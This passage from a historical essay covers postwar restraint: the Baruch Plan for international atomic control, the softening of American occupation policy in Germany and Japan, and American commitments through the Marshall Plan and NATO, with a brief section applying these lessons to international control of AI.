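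Countries could still run their own reactors on "denatured" fuel, which the board thought would produce power but would be very hard to turn into a bomb. This relied on an unproven technique, which never worked as hoped.

The Authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the system collapsed and each government seized the plants on its soil, no country would start the new arms race far ahead. Acheson and Conant thought of the scheme mainly as a warning device. It was a practical response to the commitment problem because it relied on countries quickly noticing a broken promise, rather than on everyone keeping their promises forever. It would have bound the United States too, since after the handover a later president could have made bombs only by seizing the Authority's plants or secretly building new ones.

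Lilienthal's board had meant to leave the timetable to be settled in the negotiations, but Acheson's committee insisted that the report include some discussion of stages. Bush argued that a handover in one step would leave the Soviet Union, with its much larger army, in the stronger position. Groves wanted the stages spelled out to show "where the American people would come out if someone suddenly doublecrossed them". The board gave way unhappily, fearing that other countries would see the section as a sign of distrust.

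### What Baruch changed

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for other people's report and obtained Truman's approval for several changes, which he announced to the Commission on 14 June 1946:

- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", which could include atomic attack. Acheson and Lilienthal had left penalties out.
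- No permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to block a punishment. Acheson and Lilienthal had said nothing about the veto either.
- The Authority would have "dominion" over uranium and thorium, a vaguer term than ownership. This left room for private and national mining under licence and inspection, which mining companies had lobbied for.

Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups both opposed the penalties. They argued persuasively that if a great power broke the treaty, the real punishment would be war, and the other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace and the columnist Walter Lippmann publicly said much the same about the veto. Baruch had insisted on a condition with little practical value, and he had praised it so highly at home that he could hardly drop it.

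Attacking the veto was also awkward for an American, because the United States had supported it during the 1945 negotiations over the United Nations Charter to prevent other countries from ordering American troops into action. Baruch's rule would have applied to the United States as well, but the United States could usually count on a majority and the Soviet Union could not. During the transition, only the United States would have had atomic bombs to use as punishment.

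### Who would have gone first

Nobody ever fixed a full timetable. The Acheson–Lilienthal Report, Baruch's speech and later American memoranda imply roughly this order:

| Step | Soviet Union | United States | More exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | Discusses the terms | Explains enough theory for delegates to follow, and keeps its manufacturing secrets | Neither |
| Survey of raw materials | Lets foreigners survey its uranium and thorium | Keeps its bombs and may go on making more | Soviet Union |
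| Transfer of mines and plants | Gives up its own bomb project | Hands over its plants, with the know-how for each, as the Authority becomes ready | Soviet Union at first, then both |
| Disposal of bombs | Relies on others to confirm that the bombs are gone | Dismantles its bombs and turns the material to peaceful use | United States, if the Soviet Union has hidden a plant |

The survey was the worst step for Moscow. Wallace told Truman in July that the Soviet Union had only two bargaining advantages, American ignorance of its atomic research and of its ores, and that Washington was asking it to give up both before deciding whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since the United States could have withdrawn after the early stages having given up very little. They present the survey as Baruch's demand, but Wu shows that Acheson and Lilienthal's more generous plan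 had already made it the necessary first step, so that plan also put the first serious risk on the Soviet side.

The survey's foreign inspectors would also have gathered information that the American military lacked. Its planners struggled in these years to find atomic targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about what was there. Stalin could worry about this without thinking the American government especially wicked, since a later one might listen to the officers who wanted a preventive war.

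The United States would have given up its bombs last, with no fixed date for doing so. Acheson wrote that production would have to stop "at some stage", but left the government to decide when. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2005), Baruch offered to eliminate the stockpile once the Authority could ensure that no other state could build a bomb. The Commission's majority later proposed that the Commission decide when each stage was complete, which would formally have taken the decision away from the United States. But ten of the twelve members voted with the United States, and Dmitrii Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected that any control body would in reality be American.

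*Pravda*, the Soviet party newspaper, asked why the United States should go on making bombs through most of the transition. In October 1946 Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the General Assembly that the plan was a way to keep the American monopoly. His claim was propaganda, but it fairly described the early stages. If the talks or the transition had broken down at any point before the end, the United States would still have had the only bombs.

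### Gromyko's counterproposal and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, had replied to Baruch on 19 June by proposing the reverse order, with disarmament before controls. A treaty would ban the production and use of atomic weapons and require all existing ones to be destroyed within three months. Each country would pass its own laws to punish violators. Committees would then work out how to share scientific information and check compliance, and the veto would stay.

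Gromyko proposed an agreement on disarmament first and one on control second. This order put nearly all the early risk on the United States, which would have disarmed before any inspections began. Soviet delegates conceded that nobody could guarantee the second agreement would follow. Each government was asking the other to rely on the kind of promise about later stages that it would not accept itself.

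The Soviet position softened a little that autumn. Skobeltsyn warned Moscow in October that its position looked weak because it seemed to oppose all verification. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway, draws on cables from Stalin's files and reports that Molotov then suggested adding permanent international control and special inspection bodies to the Soviet proposals, and that Stalin agreed. But the bodies would sit within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. In later talks, Soviet delegates accepted only periodic inspections of declared plants and offered almost nothing on finding hidden ones, which were the Americans' main worry.

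At the end of December 1946 the Commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report based largely on the American proposals. The report then went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it. Baruch resigned soon after the vote. The United States Energy Department's historians at OSTI say the plan was a dead letter by early 1947. Talks continued into 1948, and the General Assembly suspended them in November 1949, after the Soviet test.

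### Whether the United States meant it

The people behind the offer varied in their sincerity. Oppenheimer, Lilienthal and their colleagues seem to have believed that their plan could work. Truman was attracted to international control early in 1946 but lost interest as relations with Moscow worsened. In July he wrote to Baruch that the United States should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm against it. Baruch thought his plan was the most the United States could safely offer, and he preferred no deal to further concessions. The historian Shane Maddock has suggested that Baruch may have designed the plan as propaganda from the start. Zaidi and Dafoe judge that by mid-1946 the administration had given up hope and, like the Soviet government, was negotiating for propaganda purposes.

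American conduct during the talks did little to reassure Moscow. On 1 July, seventeen days after Baruch's speech, the United States exploded an atomic bomb over a fleet of target ships at Bikini, a Pacific atoll, and exploded another there later that month. Rivalry between the American armed services had a lot to do with the tests, so they are poor evidence of a deliberate threat. But they look like one, and a Soviet official could hardly have known the part that rivalry played.

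Later that month Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which forbade the government to share industrial atomic information with any country until Congress declared that effective safeguards existed. The ban applied even to Britain, which had helped build the bomb. But the act also said that an approved international agreement would override any conflicting part of it, a clause that would have been pointless if Congress had ruled out a deal.

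The law also shows why even a sincere president could not have fully reassured Stalin. Baruch had promised senators that the United States would disclose nothing without safeguards and make no agreement without the consent of Congress. Domestic institutions can restrain a strong power, but here they made its promises harder to believe, because Congress might refuse in the third stage what the president had promised in the first.

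There is strong evidence that Stalin would have rejected any American offer. He had begun a crash programme to build his own bomb in August 1945, and he firmly opposed foreign inspectors. Forty years later Gromyko said he was certain that Stalin would never have given the bomb up. This is weaker evidence of how a different Soviet government would have responded. The historian Vladislav Zubok has speculated that successors might have been more accommodating if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945.

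Stalin's probable refusal also makes the American offer harder to credit, because a government that expects to be refused can make a generous offer at little risk. Washington could have shown good faith by pausing bomb production during the talks, which did not require Soviet consent. It kept producing bombs, and had a security reason to do so as well as a selfish one, because so few American troops were left in Europe. The United States gave up no bombs, plants or production in 1946. The episode is good evidence that people near the top of a government with a nuclear monopoly seriously considered giving it up, but weak evidence that the government was ready to do so.

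### What Zaidi and Dafoe conclude about powerful technologies

Zaidi and Dafoe studied these years for lessons about AI and other powerful technologies. They find it remarkable that the idea of international control got as far as it did. The war and a frightening new weapon let officials propose something that would normally have sounded naive, and even believers in national power supported it for a while. That support was weak and some of it was cynical, and it faded quickly after the discovery of Soviet atomic spies and quarrels over Iran and Turkey.

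They blame secrecy for some of the worst decisions. Groves could dismiss opponents by saying they did not know the facts, and his secret estimate of uranium supplies helped persuade Truman there was no hurry. The scientists had the better forecast but little access to the president, who called Oppenheimer a "cry-baby scientist" after one meeting.

They think better policymaking probably would not have saved the plan, because it faced too many obstacles. The most fundamental was a conflict between transparency and security. Any inspections thorough enough to satisfy the United States would also have revealed Soviet targets to it. In their view, international control would have required very different circumstances, such as a Soviet Union content with a junior role, rough military equality between the two sides, leaders far more worried about the arms race, or a successful American preventive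 strike.

Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case, with much thinner evidence on the Soviet side. They also say AI differs from the bomb in ways that mostly make control harder. Private companies develop it, many more people know how it works, and a rival's work would be harder to verify. Extra nuclear weapons add little once a country is sure it can strike back after an attack, but Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having. The leading country may therefore have less reason to offer a halt.

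## The American occupations of Germany and Japan

The Soviet Union blocked Baruch's plan by withholding its consent, but Germany and Japan could refuse the Allies very little in 1945. Both had surrendered after Allied bombing that killed hundreds of thousands of civilians in each country. American troops under General Douglas MacArthur occupied most of Japan, and other American forces occupied a large part of southern Germany. Britain, France and the Soviet Union held the other German zones, and the four powers had agreed to set common policy through an Allied Control Council in Berlin.

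American officials planned a much harsher peace for Germany and Japan than the one they finally made. A common explanation is that the United States came to need strong allies against the Soviet Union. If that is the whole explanation, leniency should have begun when the rivalry did, so the dates of the decisions matter as much as their content.

### The Morgenthau Plan

In September 1944 Treasury Secretary Henry Morgenthau proposed making Germany too weak ever to fight again. The Treasury memorandum in Teaching American History's *Documents on Plans for Postwar Germany* (1944) called for destroying the arms industry, giving border regions to neighbouring countries and dividing most of the rest into two states. An international body would govern the Ruhr, the centre of German heavy industry, and countries that Germany had devastated would take its machinery. Germans would do forced labour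 abroad. The occupying army would take no responsibility for rationing, housing or jobs. Some participants in a cabinet committee wanted to go further and turn the Ruhr and the Saar, another coal region, into farmland.

Stimson, the Secretary of War, wrote to President Franklin Roosevelt on 5 September to oppose this. He argued that Germany was the largest supplier to about ten European countries and that its industry supported some 30 million more people than its farms ever had. He also objected to keeping Germans on the edge of poverty however hard they worked, which he called a condition of servitude. He wrote that such methods "do not prevent war; they tend to breed war". The letter was private and he gave moral reasons alongside practical ones, so it is fair evidence of what he believed. He did not mention needing Germany as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, though he feared "dangerous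 convulsions" if Europe rebuilt too slowly.

The State Department took a position between the two. It wanted to hold German living standards down to subsistence but leave reparations open, because the United States had "no direct interest" in collecting any. This lack of interest makes later American moderation on reparations less impressive. The war had left American factories undamaged, and the country had little use for German ones.

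Morgenthau won at first. On 15 September Roosevelt and Winston Churchill, the British prime minister, initialled a memorandum on turning Germany into a mainly agricultural and pastoral country. The text in *America at war! (1941–)*, an online collection of wartime news and documents, justifies this on the grounds that German industry could easily convert from peace to war and that injured countries had a right to take machinery. A few weeks before the presidential election, newspapers learned of the quarrel in the cabinet, and Roosevelt backed away. The Pittsburgh Press' *Punitive plan demanded for Germany* (1944) reported his statement that the State Department would guide the policy.

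Churchill had second thoughts too, and his reasons reflected an encompassing interest, though a small one. Burkart's *From Destruction to Deliverance* quotes him asking who would pay to keep 80 million nearly starving people alive, and remarking that a horse needs at least some hay if it is to pull a wagon.

### JCS 1067

Joint Chiefs of Staff directive 1067 (JCS 1067), which governed the American zone, was a compromise between the departments. Truman approved it in May 1945. The version in German History in Documents and Images' *Directive to the Commander in Chief of the U.S. Occupation Forces* (1945) required the American commander to treat Germany as "a defeated enemy nation", but not to oppress it. He was to take no steps "looking toward the economic rehabilitation of Germany" and do nothing that would raise German living standards above those of any neighbouring Allied country.

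The directive dropped the proposals to make Germany a pastoral state and to partition it. It also required the commander to prevent starvation, and any disease or unrest that might endanger his troops, so even an officer with no sympathy for Germans had to make sure they were fed. General Clay ran the American military government. His financial adviser, Lewis Douglas, thought it absurd to stop skilled workers from producing what Europe lacked, and he soon resigned.

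### Hunger, steel and the road to JCS 1779

American views began to change within months of the surrender. The Governmental Affairs Institute's *Study of Policy Guidance Provided for US Military Government in Germany, WWII*, a history prepared for the Army, finds that by the autumn of 1945 most of the military government's economic staff already favoured rehabilitation. On 6 October its industry division argued that a few specific controls could keep Germany from rearming, and that Germany's neighbours could not recover unless German industry did. A board under the economist Calvin Hoover proposed a standard of living like that of 1932, a depression year. The board warned that severe industrial disarmament would make even that standard hard to reach.

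Clay distanced himself from the board's report. He told Washington that it was not official policy and that Hoover "abhors destruction" and leaned towards leniency. At a State Department meeting in November, Clay said that the Soviet Union was willing to run Germany as a single unit and that France was blocking it. The staff who wanted to rebuild German industry were therefore making their case while their chief still expected to work with the Soviet Union.

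Washington still wanted tighter limits on German industry than Clay did. When the four powers negotiated those limits early in 1946, the State Department suggested leaving capacity for 3.5 million tons of steel a year, less than any other occupier proposed. Clay thought 7.8 million desirable but offered 5.8 million. The British, whose zone included the Ruhr and who were paying to feed it, insisted on 7.5 million and preferred nine million. The agreement of March 1946 allowed a capacity of 7.5 million tons but capped output at 5.8 million unless the Control Council approved more. It cut heavy industry to about half its 1938 level and banned some products altogether, including aluminium and synthetic rubber.

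By then Germans in the American zone were going hungry. The official ration was 1,550 calories a day, which American officials knew was too low to keep people healthy for long. Worldwide, only about 11 million tons of wheat were available to meet a need for 20 million, and by May and June the ration for an ordinary adult had fallen to 1,180 calories.

In March Clay told Washington that without more grain he would have to cut the ration to 900 calories, and would then need more troops to keep order. He also warned that people in the Soviet zone were still getting 1,550 calories, which would make communism look attractive. He received 50,000 tons a month until June. Clay may well have believed in the communist danger, but he also needed a persuasive argument because he was competing with other hungry countries for scarce wheat.

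The cost of feeding Germany also pushed the Allies to let its industry recover. Britain rationed bread at home in July 1946, which it had not done during the war, partly to feed its German zone. By early 1947 American and British taxpayers were spending nearly $600 million a year to keep Germans in the two zones from starving. Former president Herbert Hoover, whom Truman had sent to investigate, reported in March 1947 that a pastoral Germany was impossible unless the Allies killed or removed 25 million people. Germany needed exports to pay for imported food, and it could not export much while the Allies kept factories closed.

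The four powers had based their plan for German industry on the assumption that they would pool German resources. The Soviet Union refused to pool them until each zone could pay its own way, and in May 1946 Clay suspended most dismantling for reparations in his zone. In December the United States and Britain agreed to merge their zones economically.

The foreign ministers of the four powers met in Moscow in March 1947 and agreed on almost nothing. The Soviets wanted reparations from current production and proposed to balance German trade by cutting imports, which would have lowered food consumption to about 1,100 calories a day. George Marshall, the American Secretary of State, answered that the Soviet Union seemed to be "trying to sell the same house twice", and that he would not leave Germany as "a congested slum or an economic poor house".

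American officials were rewriting JCS 1067 at the time, and their drafts show when the Moscow meeting changed their priorities. On 11 April they still put agreement among the four powers first. By 16 May, with the talks over, the economic union of the western zones came first and four-power agreement had become an afterthought. In a draft four days later, they started from the needs of European recovery, which they said required a productive Germany, and preventing German aggression was no longer the main aim. The Governmental Affairs Institute describes this as the end of a philosophy of "punishment and moral superiority".

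The Joint Chiefs issued the result as JCS 1779 in July. The text, printed in the *Military government weekly information bulletin* (1947) of the American forces' headquarters in Europe (USFET), still required reparations and disarmament. But it ruled out any reparations that would cost the United States money or delay German self-support, and it allowed Germans to raise their living standards later. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Editorial Note*, the government released higher limits for industry in the American and British zones on 29 August, allowing 10.7 million tons of steel a year.

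### Reparations in the Soviet zone

The Soviet Union treated its zone of Germany very differently, removing roughly a third of the zone's industrial capacity, from whole factories to second railway tracks. In 1946 it began to dismantle less, and instead took over about 200 of the largest firms and shipped out their products. This was more profitable because a working factory could supply goods every year, while dismantled machines often rusted in railway sidings.

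Moscow put the total by 1953 at about $4.3 billion in prewar prices. Most later estimates are higher, from about $10 billion to $14 billion or more, partly because they count items the Soviet accounts left out or undervalued. In the first years, the deliveries and the cost of the Soviet army took well over a quarter of the zone's output. By comparison, the American headquarters reported in July 1947 that equipment worth 53.7 million Reichsmarks, or about $21 million at the prewar exchange rate, had left its zone as reparations. Some of it went to the Soviet Union.

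The two occupiers differed in more than their systems of government. The German invasion had wrecked much of the western Soviet Union, which badly needed machinery and had a strong claim to it. Germany had also occupied and plundered France, which had an elected government but still planned to use its zone's coal and labour to modernize its own economy. Burkart compares the plan to running an economic colony. French conduct suggests that need mattered at least as much as democracy did.

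In *Does Conquest Pay?*, Liberman (1996) found that ruthless occupiers can profit from industrial societies. He studied the German occupations of both world wars, the French occupation of the Ruhr in the 1920s, the Japanese empire, and Soviet control of Eastern Europe. His finding challenges a popular explanation for American moderation, that a modern country cannot profit from conquering another because a resentful population will not work for its conqueror. People in a developed economy have more to lose, and an occupier can use its railways, police, ration cards and company records to control them. Liberman thought it conservative to count a conquered industrial country as worth half as much economically as a willing ally. Conquest yielded little where the occupier lacked the will to use force, had too little time, or held a poor country.

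In *Vassals can be good for you*, a sceptical review of the book, Danchev asks whether conquest was profitable in places such as Bosnia and Chechnya. Those wars are weak evidence about industrial societies whose governments have surrendered. A better objection is that the gains from conquest may not last. *The empire strikes back*, an article from the 1980s, argues that Eastern Europe's contribution to Soviet security, growth and stability declined over the postwar decades, until the empire became a liability. The Soviet Union used tanks to put down a workers' rising against the East German government in June 1953, and cancelled the remaining reparations with effect from 1954. By 1961 roughly three million people had left East Germany for the West.

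Eastern Germany seems to have been profitable for the Soviet Union for about a decade and expensive later. That is enough to reject the claim that the United States held back because exploitation was bound to fail. If it had firmly controlled western Germany's industry, it could probably have extracted a good deal. But after the war it was by far the richest country, and its manufacturers did not want a flood of confiscated goods. Liberman's evidence is also less relevant to the Morgenthau Plan, which aimed to destroy German industry rather than use it.

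### Japan before 1947

MacArthur's orders for Japan resembled JCS 1067. In November 1945 the Joint Chiefs told him to take no responsibility for rebuilding the Japanese economy or for maintaining any particular standard of living. His political choices were more generous, and he made most of them early.

The United States kept Emperor Hirohito on the throne. A Gallup poll in mid-1945 found that a third of Americans wanted to execute him and about 7 percent wanted to leave him alone or make use of him. Australia wanted to try him as a war criminal. In January 1946 MacArthur cabled Washington that he had found no evidence against the emperor, and that indicting him would provoke so much resistance that the occupation might need a million troops for an indefinite number of years.

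The cable is weaker evidence than it first appears that the burden of a harsher course prevented it. MacArthur had already decided to rule through the emperor, his staff had not looked hard for evidence against him, and nobody has found a serious calculation behind the million troops. MacArthur did have good reason to value Hirohito's help, because Japanese forces across Asia had laid down their arms when the emperor told them to. The Japanese government had also made keeping the throne its one condition for surrender. Washington did not promise this, but its reply in August 1945 implied that the emperor would stay for the time being, under the orders of the Allied commander.

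MacArthur used the emperor's position to press the Japanese government to accept a new constitution. In February 1946 he rejected a draft by the Japanese cabinet that proposed only modest changes, and had his own staff write another in about a week. The new draft made the emperor a symbol without power, renounced war and gave women equal rights. MacArthur's officers told Japanese ministers that accepting it would help protect the emperor from those who wanted to put him on trial. MacArthur was in a hurry because the Far Eastern Commission, a body of eleven Allied countries, was about to gain a say over constitutional change, and several members were hostile to the throne. The constitution came into force in May 1947. The occupiers denied the Japanese government a free choice, but the constitution gave most Japanese more rights than they had ever had.

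The land reform of October 1946 also used the occupier's power to benefit ordinary people. The Japanese government bought the rented land of absentee landlords, along with any that resident landlords held above a small limit, and resold it to the tenants. Inflation soon made the payments trivial. Tenants worked about 46 percent of the farmland at the end of the war and about 10 percent by 1950. American officials had political reasons for the policy, since they blamed rural poverty for militarism and hoped that farmers who owned their land would resist communism, but the United States took none of the land.

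Japan was as hungry as Germany. In March 1946 the ration was 1,050 calories, officials feared it would fall by more than half by May, and Washington gave Japan priority for wheat. Yoshida Shigeru, who became prime minister that spring, later recalled that his government had asked for 4.5 million tons of food and got through the year on about 700,000. The officials who made the request had evidently exaggerated. From 1946 to 1951 the United States provided Japan with about $1.8 billion in aid, at first mostly food, and Japan later agreed to repay $490 million. But the Japanese government also had to pay for the occupation forces' housing and services, which initially took up about a third of its ordinary budget.

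### The change of course in Japan

Edwin Pauley, an oil executive and Truman's representative on reparations, proposed removing Japan's aircraft and ball-bearing factories, half its machine-tool capacity and much of its steel industry, and rebuilding them in the Asian countries that Japan had invaded. Later American missions kept reducing the list of facilities to be removed.

| Proposal | Date | Value to be removed (millions of 1939 yen) |
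|---|---|---|
| Pauley's plan | 1946 | 2,466 |
| Overseas Consultants, an engineering group | March 1948 | 1,648 |
| Johnston committee of businessmen | April 1948 | 662 |
| Actual removals | By May 1949 | About 160 |

In May 1949 the United States announced that it would remove nothing more.

William Draper, an investment banker, did much to bring about the change. He had been Clay's economic adviser in Germany, and became Under Secretary of the Army in 1947. The Army had to ask a cost-cutting Congress for the money to feed Japan, and Draper wanted Japan to support itself. The diplomat George Kennan, who visited Tokyo in March 1948, argued for the change on strategic grounds, fearing that a poor and unsettled Japan would turn to communism once American troops left. In October Truman approved NSC 13/2, a policy paper that combined the two arguments. It made economic recovery the main aim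 after security, directed MacArthur not to press further reforms, and eased the purge of wartime officials and businessmen.

The occupation authorities also scaled back other reforms. They had marked 325 large companies for possible break-up but divided fewer than twenty. They had encouraged trade unions in 1945, but MacArthur banned a general strike in early 1947 and had the Japanese government take away public employees' right to strike in 1948.

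Japan signed a peace treaty with 48 countries at San Francisco in September 1951. The signatories agreed that Japan should pay for the damage it had done but lacked the means to pay in full. Countries it had occupied could negotiate for goods and services, and Burma, the Philippines, Indonesia and South Vietnam eventually obtained promises worth about $1 billion. The Soviet Union refused to sign, and neither Chinese government was invited. On the same day, Japan signed a security treaty that let American forces stay. The occupation ended in April 1952, but Japan had little freedom to refuse the American bases because nobody expected the US Senate to approve one treaty without the other.

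### Who paid for the leniency

People other than the victors bore much of the cost. The factories that Pauley proposed taking from Japan as reparations would have gone to China and the Philippines, among others, but they never arrived because the United States was generous to Japan.

Restraint failed most badly in eastern Germany, where neighbouring countries wanted the land for themselves. The region suffered something closer to the fate of Melos. Poland and the Soviet Union took about a quarter of Germany's prewar territory, drove out the Germans who had not already fled, and settled their own people there. Czechoslovakia and other countries expelled their German minorities. About 12 million people lost their homes, and estimates of the dead range from about 500,000 to 2 million. At the Potsdam conference in 1945, the United States agreed to "orderly and humane" transfers from Poland, Czechoslovakia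 and Hungary, though it did not carry out the expulsions itself. American officials later complained that the transfers were inhumane.

In the American zone in 1945, the army held vast numbers of surrendered soldiers in open-air camps along the Rhine, where several thousand, perhaps as many as ten thousand, died. It handed some 700,000 prisoners to France as labourers, so a version of the forced labour Morgenthau had proposed did take place. It also interned civilians because of the office or rank they had held. The Governmental Affairs Institute gives more than 90,000 such prisoners in late 1945, and 25,000 more from military and paramilitary organizations. In 1946 Washington allowed Clay to release dying internees, on condition that he rearrest any who recovered. The occupiers detained people without specific charges until the directive of 1947 forbade most such detention.

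Both occupations limited speech while teaching democracy. When Bavarian politicians openly opposed the law for removing Nazis from public life, the military government suppressed the criticism and extracted statements of support from them. Censors in Japan opened some 330 million letters. They also banned criticism of the occupation, restricted accounts of what the atomic bombs had done, and forbade any mention of censorship.

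The United States also took German patents, industrial secrets and scientists on a large scale. The Soviet foreign minister claimed in 1947 that the United States and Britain had taken $10 billion worth. The historian John Gimbel later judged that figure not far-fetched, though most of the material never had a market price.

In Japan, the Americans wanted Okinawa most. They had captured the island in a battle that killed perhaps 100,000 civilians, and they kept it under American rule for twenty years after the rest of Japan regained its independence. The military seized farmland for bases, sometimes by force. In September 1947 an adviser to Hirohito, whom MacArthur had spared, told the Americans that the emperor hoped they would stay on Okinawa under a long lease that left Japan formally sovereign. The people of Okinawa, who would remain under American control, had no part in the decision.

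### Testing the Cold War explanation

The rivalry with Moscow has no single starting date, but it was open policy by March 1947, when Truman asked Congress for money to resist communism in Greece and Turkey. The important decisions came both before and after that month.

| Matter | Position by early 1947 | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| German industry | No pastoral state, but tight limits on output | Higher limits from August 1947, with recovery as the aim |
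| Food | Emergency imports to both countries | Larger aid, increasingly for raw materials |
| Japanese government and land | Emperor kept, constitution written, land reform begun | Little |
| Japanese reparations | Pauley's severe plan | Nearly all cancelled |
| Purges and big business in Japan | Purges and break-ups under way | Washington reversed or abandoned most of them |
| Okinawa | American military rule, future undecided | Long-term American control |

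Tøllefsen (2006) argues in *The American occupation of Germany* that worsening relations with the Soviet Union were undoubtedly the main reason American policy there changed, though the dire economy, quarrels with France and pressure at home also contributed. The drafts of JCS 1779 support this explanation for the final step. It fits the first steps less well, since Stimson defeated the pastoral plan while the Soviet Union was still an ally, and in 1945 the economic staff wanted recovery. The Cold War explains much of the effort to make Germany and Japan prosperous, but the United States had already decided not to ruin them.

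However, some officials were thinking about the Soviet Union before the war had ended. While the departments were still arguing over JCS 1067, *Memorandum From the Department of the Treasury* warned that building Germany up "as a bulwark against Russia and communism" would lead to a third world war. Morgenthau's staff probably would not have attacked that idea unless they thought someone held it. Stimson and others may have had strategic reasons they did not write down.

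Rivalry also did not make the Americans gentler towards everyone. In 1949 and 1950 the Japanese government and employers, with MacArthur's encouragement, dismissed more than 20,000 suspected communists from their jobs. At the same time, many of the men he had purged for their part in the war were preparing to return to public life.

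## How the United States tied itself to weaker allies after 1945

The war left the United States far stronger than its allies as well as its enemies. Britain was close to bankruptcy, France had just come through four years of German occupation, and American factories made nearly half of the world's manufactured goods. The United States founded or joined a series of permanent organizations in which much smaller countries had a say, when it could have dictated terms to Western Europe or withdrawn, as it had after the First World War.

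### The bargain in *After Victory*

Ikenberry (2000), in *After Victory*, sets out the best-known explanation. He compares the settlements that followed the great wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945, and adds the end of the Cold War. Each gave one state a "windfall" of power. That state could dominate the others, abandon them, or try to build an order that they would accept and that would last. His case for building an order runs roughly as follows:

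1. The winner's lead will shrink as other countries recover. If it takes everything it can now, it has to enforce each demand by force or threats, and it will later face resentful countries with less strength.
2. It therefore does better to give up some immediate gains in return for rules that will still suit it when it is weaker.
3. Weaker states have reasons to refuse. They fear that the winner will dominate them, or leave them when they need it. If they expect its lead to shrink, they may also get better terms by waiting.
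4. To win them over, the winner has to limit its own power where they can see it, by joining organizations that oblige it to consult them and follow common rules.
5. Governments then build budgets, military plans and trade around these organizations, and leaving becomes expensive for every member, including the strongest. Ikenberry calls such institutions "sticky".

He compares the result to a constitution, which limits what he calls "the returns to power". The losers of an election can accept defeat because the constitution bars the winners from seizing their property or cancelling the next vote.

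Ikenberry expects the bargain to work best when the gap in power is large, because the winner can then give up more and the others have more to fear. He also expects it to hold better among democracies.

Ikenberry's theory addresses the commitment problem. The institutions he describes cannot force a state to keep its promises, but they give it more to lose by breaking them. He attributes restraint to long-term self-interest, so his theory predicts it only from leaders who care about the long term.

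### The Marshall Plan

In June 1947 Secretary of State Marshall offered American help for European recovery and said that the initiative had to come from Europe. Sixteen countries met in Paris that summer to draw up a joint programme. They first estimated that they needed about $29 billion over four years, then cut this to about $22 billion after American officials warned that Congress would never pay that much. Truman asked Congress for $17 billion. By 1952 the United States had provided about $13 billion, most of it in grants. The total equalled roughly 5 percent of American output in 1948. Britain received about $3.2 billion, France $2.7 billion, Italy $1.5 billion and western Germany $1.4 billion.

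Congress gave the final say over Marshall Plan money to an American agency, the Economic Cooperation Administration. But in 1948 American officials asked the recipients to propose how to divide the first year's aid, working through a new body called the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation. Each government submitted a plan of what it needed to import, and the others questioned it. Four officials, from Britain, France, Italy and the Netherlands, then recommended the shares. The governments quarrelled bitterly over the result, and the next year they left the job to two senior officials of the organization. The procedure made the governments show each other their accounts, and it meant that Washington usually faced one joint proposal, which was harder to dismiss than sixteen separate requests.

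Besides seeking a shared budget, the United States pressed the Europeans to form a customs union and to give the new organization real authority over its members. Britain refused but kept receiving aid. This is better evidence of restraint than the aid itself, because the Americans could have punished Britain by cutting its aid and did not.

The United States sometimes used its aid as leverage. In March 1948 Marshall warned Italians that aid would stop if the communists won the coming election, and the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly paid the communists' opponents. Washington later threatened to cut off aid to the Netherlands over the war in Indonesia. Recipients also had to set aside an amount of their own currency equal to their grants, and they needed American consent to spend most of it. The United States also had a selfish reason to be generous, because much of the money bought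 American goods and a recovered Europe would buy more.

### What Washington gave up and kept in NATO

Twelve countries founded the military alliance NATO by signing the North Atlantic Treaty in April 1949. The treaty and the practices that developed under it limited the United States in some ways but not others.

| Matter | What the United States accepted | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| War in Europe | An attack on one member counts as an attack on all | Each member chooses its own response, and Congress keeps its power to declare war |
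| Quarrels between members | A promise to settle them peacefully | No court or penalty if it breaks the promise |
| Decisions | A council in which all members must agree | An American officer has always commanded the allied forces in Europe |
| Nuclear weapons | Consultation, and later joint planning | The president alone can order the use of American weapons |
| Duration | No right to leave for twenty years | After that, one year's notice |

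European and Canadian diplomats spent months in Washington helping to draft the North Atlantic Treaty. They wanted it to commit every member automatically to fight if one was attacked. Leading US senators refused and tried to remove any mention of military action. The allies protested, and the final text lets each member take whatever action it thinks necessary, "including the use of armed force".

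Ikenberry thinks this kind of access made American power easier to live with. Foreign governments could follow the argument in Congress and the newspapers rather than guess at American plans, as they would have to with a closed government. If the State Department turned them down, they could try a senator or another department. Sudden changes of policy were unlikely because so many people had to agree to them. Roland, a historian who reviewed the book, also stresses the allies' eagerness to bind the Americans to their defence.

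The historian J. M. Roberts was less impressed, and recalls in *Pushing Restraint* (2001) that nineteenth-century European statesmen often complained that British governments answerable to Parliament could not commit their successors. Baruch had the same difficulty with Congress in 1946. Openness helps allies notice when a democracy's policy is shifting and gives them a chance to object, but the next election can still undo the promise. NATO also did not depend on every member being a democracy, since Portugal, one of its founders, was a dictatorship.

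The United States may also have had little wish to dominate Western Europe. In 1949 Acheson, by then Secretary of State, assured the Senate that the treaty would not require large numbers of American troops in Europe. Two years later Truman was sending four more divisions. *Stuck Onshore* (2024), a study of the alliance's first decade, argues that Washington kept trying to build up France and West Germany so that it could bring its soldiers home. The plan failed largely because the allies obstructed it, fearing that the Soviet Union might attack before West Germany's new army was ready. On this account, the United States mainly gave up the freedom to leave. That was a real loss, but it isn't restraint in the strict sense, because leaving would not have taken from the allies anything that Washington wanted for itself.

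France provided a clearer test in 1966, when President Charles de Gaulle withdrew his forces from NATO's joint command and told the Americans to remove their troops and bases. The Americans left within about a year. By contrast, the Soviet Union invaded Hungary in 1956, days after the Hungarian government announced that it was leaving the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet alliance. Moscow had more to lose than Washington, because Hungary was also abandoning communist rule, while France remained an ally under the North Atlantic Treaty. Still, the United States had powerful forces in France and gave up valuable bases because a weaker government asked it to.

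### Schweller's objection

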